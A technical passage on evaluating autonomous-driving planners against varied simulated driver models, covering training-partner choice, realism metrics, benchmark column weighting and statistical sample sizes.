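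The researchers describe GigaFlow as a highly effective way to prepare a planner for different drivers, but their results give less support for using the method at a smaller scale. With the normal settings, the network trained on varied rewards caused collisions in 3.7% of interactive scenes among IDM drivers, compared with 4.0% for the ordinary self-play planner. The two networks also had different controls, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of varied rewards.

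GigaFlow trained for ten days and covered 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, whereas Distelzweig and colleagues trained for about 20 hours. GigaFlow's designers also had to tune nine reward terms. To separate the effect of variety from the effect of longer training, researchers could train two copies of the same network for equally long, one with fixed rewards and one with varied rewards, and test both among drivers that were not in their training.

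Varied rewards alone do not make any of these drivers inattentive. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* suggests adding "blind" drivers, which cannot see some of the vehicles around them, to the training.

### Which drivers make good training partners

Jiang and colleagues (October 2026) asked whether a realistic driver model is also a good one to train against. They fitted driver models to the highD motorway recordings and used these models to control the traffic in highway-env, on a three-lane road with 20 vehicles. The table shows how often the simulated drivers crashed or left the road.

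| Driver model | Crash rate | Left the road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gipps with MOBIL | 0% | 0% |
| Krauß with MOBIL | 0% | 0% |
| IDM with MOBIL | 0.06% | 0% |
| Simple neural network | 63% | 75% |
| Network that predicts several possible actions | 49% | 41% |
| Network that also uses past motion | 45% | 5% |
| Random accelerations | 91% | 52% |
| Random accelerations, with wilder steering | 98% | 87% |

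Each planner trained against one model for 40,000 steps. This training was repeated three times, and every planner was tested for 100 episodes against each of the eight models. The test versions of the fitted models came from different recordings than the training versions. A planner earned rewards for driving fast without colliding, with a bonus for using the right-hand lane.

In IDM traffic, planners trained among Gipps drivers, Krauß drivers or any of the three learned models did better than the planner trained among IDM drivers, which averaged a reward of 26.9.

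These IDM drivers follow unusually closely, however. According to the published fit, half of them have a desired time gap of less than about 0.37 s. At 20 m/s, a driver with the median values would follow 9 m behind another car, compared with 35.7 m for the typical settings in the earlier examples. Jiang and colleagues fitted the formula to accelerations, which Treiber and Kesting found to be a poor guide to a driver's preferred gap. The result might not hold for IDM drivers who leave more room.

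Planners trained among the crash-prone learned drivers generally performed just as well in rule-based traffic, while planners trained among orderly rule-based drivers did worse among learned ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training among difficult drivers helps a planner learn to cope with danger, provided the drivers' behaviour still has some structure. They describe the planners trained among random drivers as performing poorly, even though random drivers crashed most often.

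Short training may also have contributed. A planner that trains for 40,000 steps in orderly traffic may see few near-collisions, and more training might make up some of the difference. Running the same test after 400,000 and 4 million steps would show whether the learned drivers keep their advantage.

The overall comparison also favours planners that are good at avoiding erratic cars. Jiang and colleagues rank training partners by the planner's average reward across all eight test models, and five of those models crash in about 45% of cases or more. This gives such planners a higher average than they would have in ordinary traffic, but it doesn't affect the result in the IDM column.

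### Realism did not reliably identify the best partner

Jiang and colleagues then checked whether standard realism measures could have picked the best training partner in advance. For each measure, they took the driver model it rated most realistic and calculated

regret = (best reward − reward with the chosen model) / (best reward − worst reward)

A regret of 0 means that the measure picked the best partner, and 1 means that it picked the worst.

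On the motorway, comparing the distributions of speed, acceleration, distance to the car ahead and relative speed, and averaging the four results, gave a regret of 0. This method selected the simple neural network with a 63% crash rate. Its cars had realistic speeds and distances overall, and none of the four quantities measures crashes.

The same kind of average gave a regret of 1 in a second task, in which a robot had to take an object from a person's hand. Using relative speed alone led to the choice of a random driver on the motorway, with a regret of 0.45. Another common measure, the Fréchet distance, compares the average and spread of two sets of trajectories. Its regret on the motorway ranged from 0 to 0.85, depending on how the researchers summarised the trajectories.

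To find out which driver models are useful to train against, a team still has to train planners against them and test the results. Several measures did well on the motorway, and someone who only wants to train driving software may not care about the robot task. But each measure was used to choose from only eight driver models, five of which crashed far more often than people do.

### Whether more driver types make a better test

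One objection is that this approach replaces one unrealistic test with eight unrealistic tests, and averaging the scores does not make the drivers behave more like people. A planner could lose points for failing to deal with a driver who waits at an empty junction, even if it would rarely meet such a driver on the road.

The objection is strong if the average is meant to predict performance among people, but it matters less if the tester wants to know whether a conclusion depends on the choice of driver model. If one planner beats another with each of IDM, learned and self-play drivers, a fault in any one model is unlikely to explain the result. If the planners' ranking changes with the type of driver, the tester can look at the episodes responsible and judge which drivers behaved more like people.

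Agreement between columns is much weaker evidence when the drivers share a fault. None of BehaviorBench's drivers deliberately reproduces a distracted person, so a planner could do well in every column and still leave too little room for a late reaction. Each new column should therefore add a kind of behaviour that the others lack. A possible set is:

| Driver type | Weakness it can reveal | Another reason for a low score |
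| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard IDM | Basic failures in orderly traffic | IDM cars ignore neighbouring lanes |
| IDM with a delayed reaction | Merging into gaps that are too short | A collision the planner could not have prevented |
| Driver learned from recordings | Poor response to common human behaviour | Simulated cars stop for too long |
| Self-play driver from another developer | Dependence on familiar habits | Habits that no human driver has |
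| Slow, hesitant driver | Getting stuck instead of going round | No safe way past |
| Log replay | Failure to give way | Replayed cars cannot respond |

It helps to leave at least one of these driver types out of planner training, so that the planner can be tested on a kind of driver that was not in its training. Jiang and colleagues fitted the same eight models to new recordings, which only tests whether a planner can handle new parameter values.

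### Weighting the columns

Averaging a benchmark's columns with equal weights can give one driver model too much influence. Half of BehaviorBench's columns come from the same network, and the mixed-traffic column contains the same three driving styles as the columns beside it. PDM-Closed leads the self-play planner by 0.4 points on the random set when all columns have equal weight, and by 2.5 points when the four related columns count as one.

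Ideally, each weight would match how often a planner meets that kind of driver on the road. But these driver types are not measured groups of real people, so nobody knows the right weights. Testers can report the weights at which the ranking reverses. With only the IDM and mixed columns, PDM-Closed ranks above the self-play planner if IDM traffic gets more than about 40% of the weight. A reader who thinks IDM drivers deserve much less than that would choose the self-play planner.

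Judging a planner by its worst column requires no weights, but it can mislead if the drivers in that column make success impossible. On the interactive set, the self-play planner's worst column is log replay. Before treating this as the planner's main weakness, a tester should check how many of the collisions happened because a replayed car could not respond. Collision rates are also a better measure of safety than overall scores, because smoother driving elsewhere can offset a few collisions in the overall score.

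### How many scenes and training runs

Small differences between cells can be due to chance. When two planners drive the same scenes, the number needed is roughly

n = 7.84 × (σ / d)²

Here d is the true difference in average score, and σ is the standard deviation of the difference from scene to scene. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. In BehaviorBench, a planner either scores zero or gets most of the points, so σ is large, perhaps 50 points for PDM-Closed and the self-play planner. The collision figures below use a similar formula and assume that the two planners' collisions are unrelated.

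| Difference to detect | Scenes needed |
| --- | --- |
| 10 points of score | About 200 |
| 5 points | About 800 |
| 2 points | About 4,900 |
| Collisions in 4% of scenes against 0.5% | About 280 |
| Collisions in 2% against 1% | About 2,300 |

By this estimate, 1,000 scenes are enough to support the reversal between PDM-Closed and the self-play planner, though only just in mixed traffic. The differences are 5.8 points and, in mixed traffic, 3.8 points. The margin of error on each is about 3.5 points, which also allows for variation between training runs.

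Repeating the same scenes adds less information than using new ones. In the study with 30 minutes of human driving, the published margin on the 3.8% collision rate is ±0.4 points. That is the standard error for 2,000 independent runs, but the runs came from only 200 scenes. If repeated runs of a scene nearly always end the same way, the standard error is closer to 1.4 points, and the fall from 3.8% to 2.8% among IDM drivers could easily be chance.

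Planners trained by trial and error also differ from one training run to the next. If their scores have a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, detecting a 5-point difference between two training methods takes about six runs of each method, and BehaviorBench has only three. Under log replay on the interactive set, the combined planner's standard deviation was 5.6 points, which would raise the requirement to about 20 runs of each. Learned drivers also vary between training runs, so a team that finds a surprising result in one column should retrain those drivers and repeat the test.

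Computing time limits how many combinations of planner, driver type and scene a team can test. Five planners, each tested with eight driver types in 2,000 scenes, require 80,000 runs. Distelzweig and colleagues timed a simple IDM test at 1.84 s per scene in their simulator and 27.25 s in nuPlan. At those speeds, one processor core would need about 41 hours for all the runs in their simulator and 25 days in nuPlan.

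A large table also produces false alarms. Five planners form ten pairs, so comparing each pair in eight columns gives 80 comparisons. Even if all the planners were equally good, about four comparisons would look statistically significant at the 5% level. Testers can guard against this by choosing the most important comparisons in advance and retesting any unexpected reversal on new scenes.
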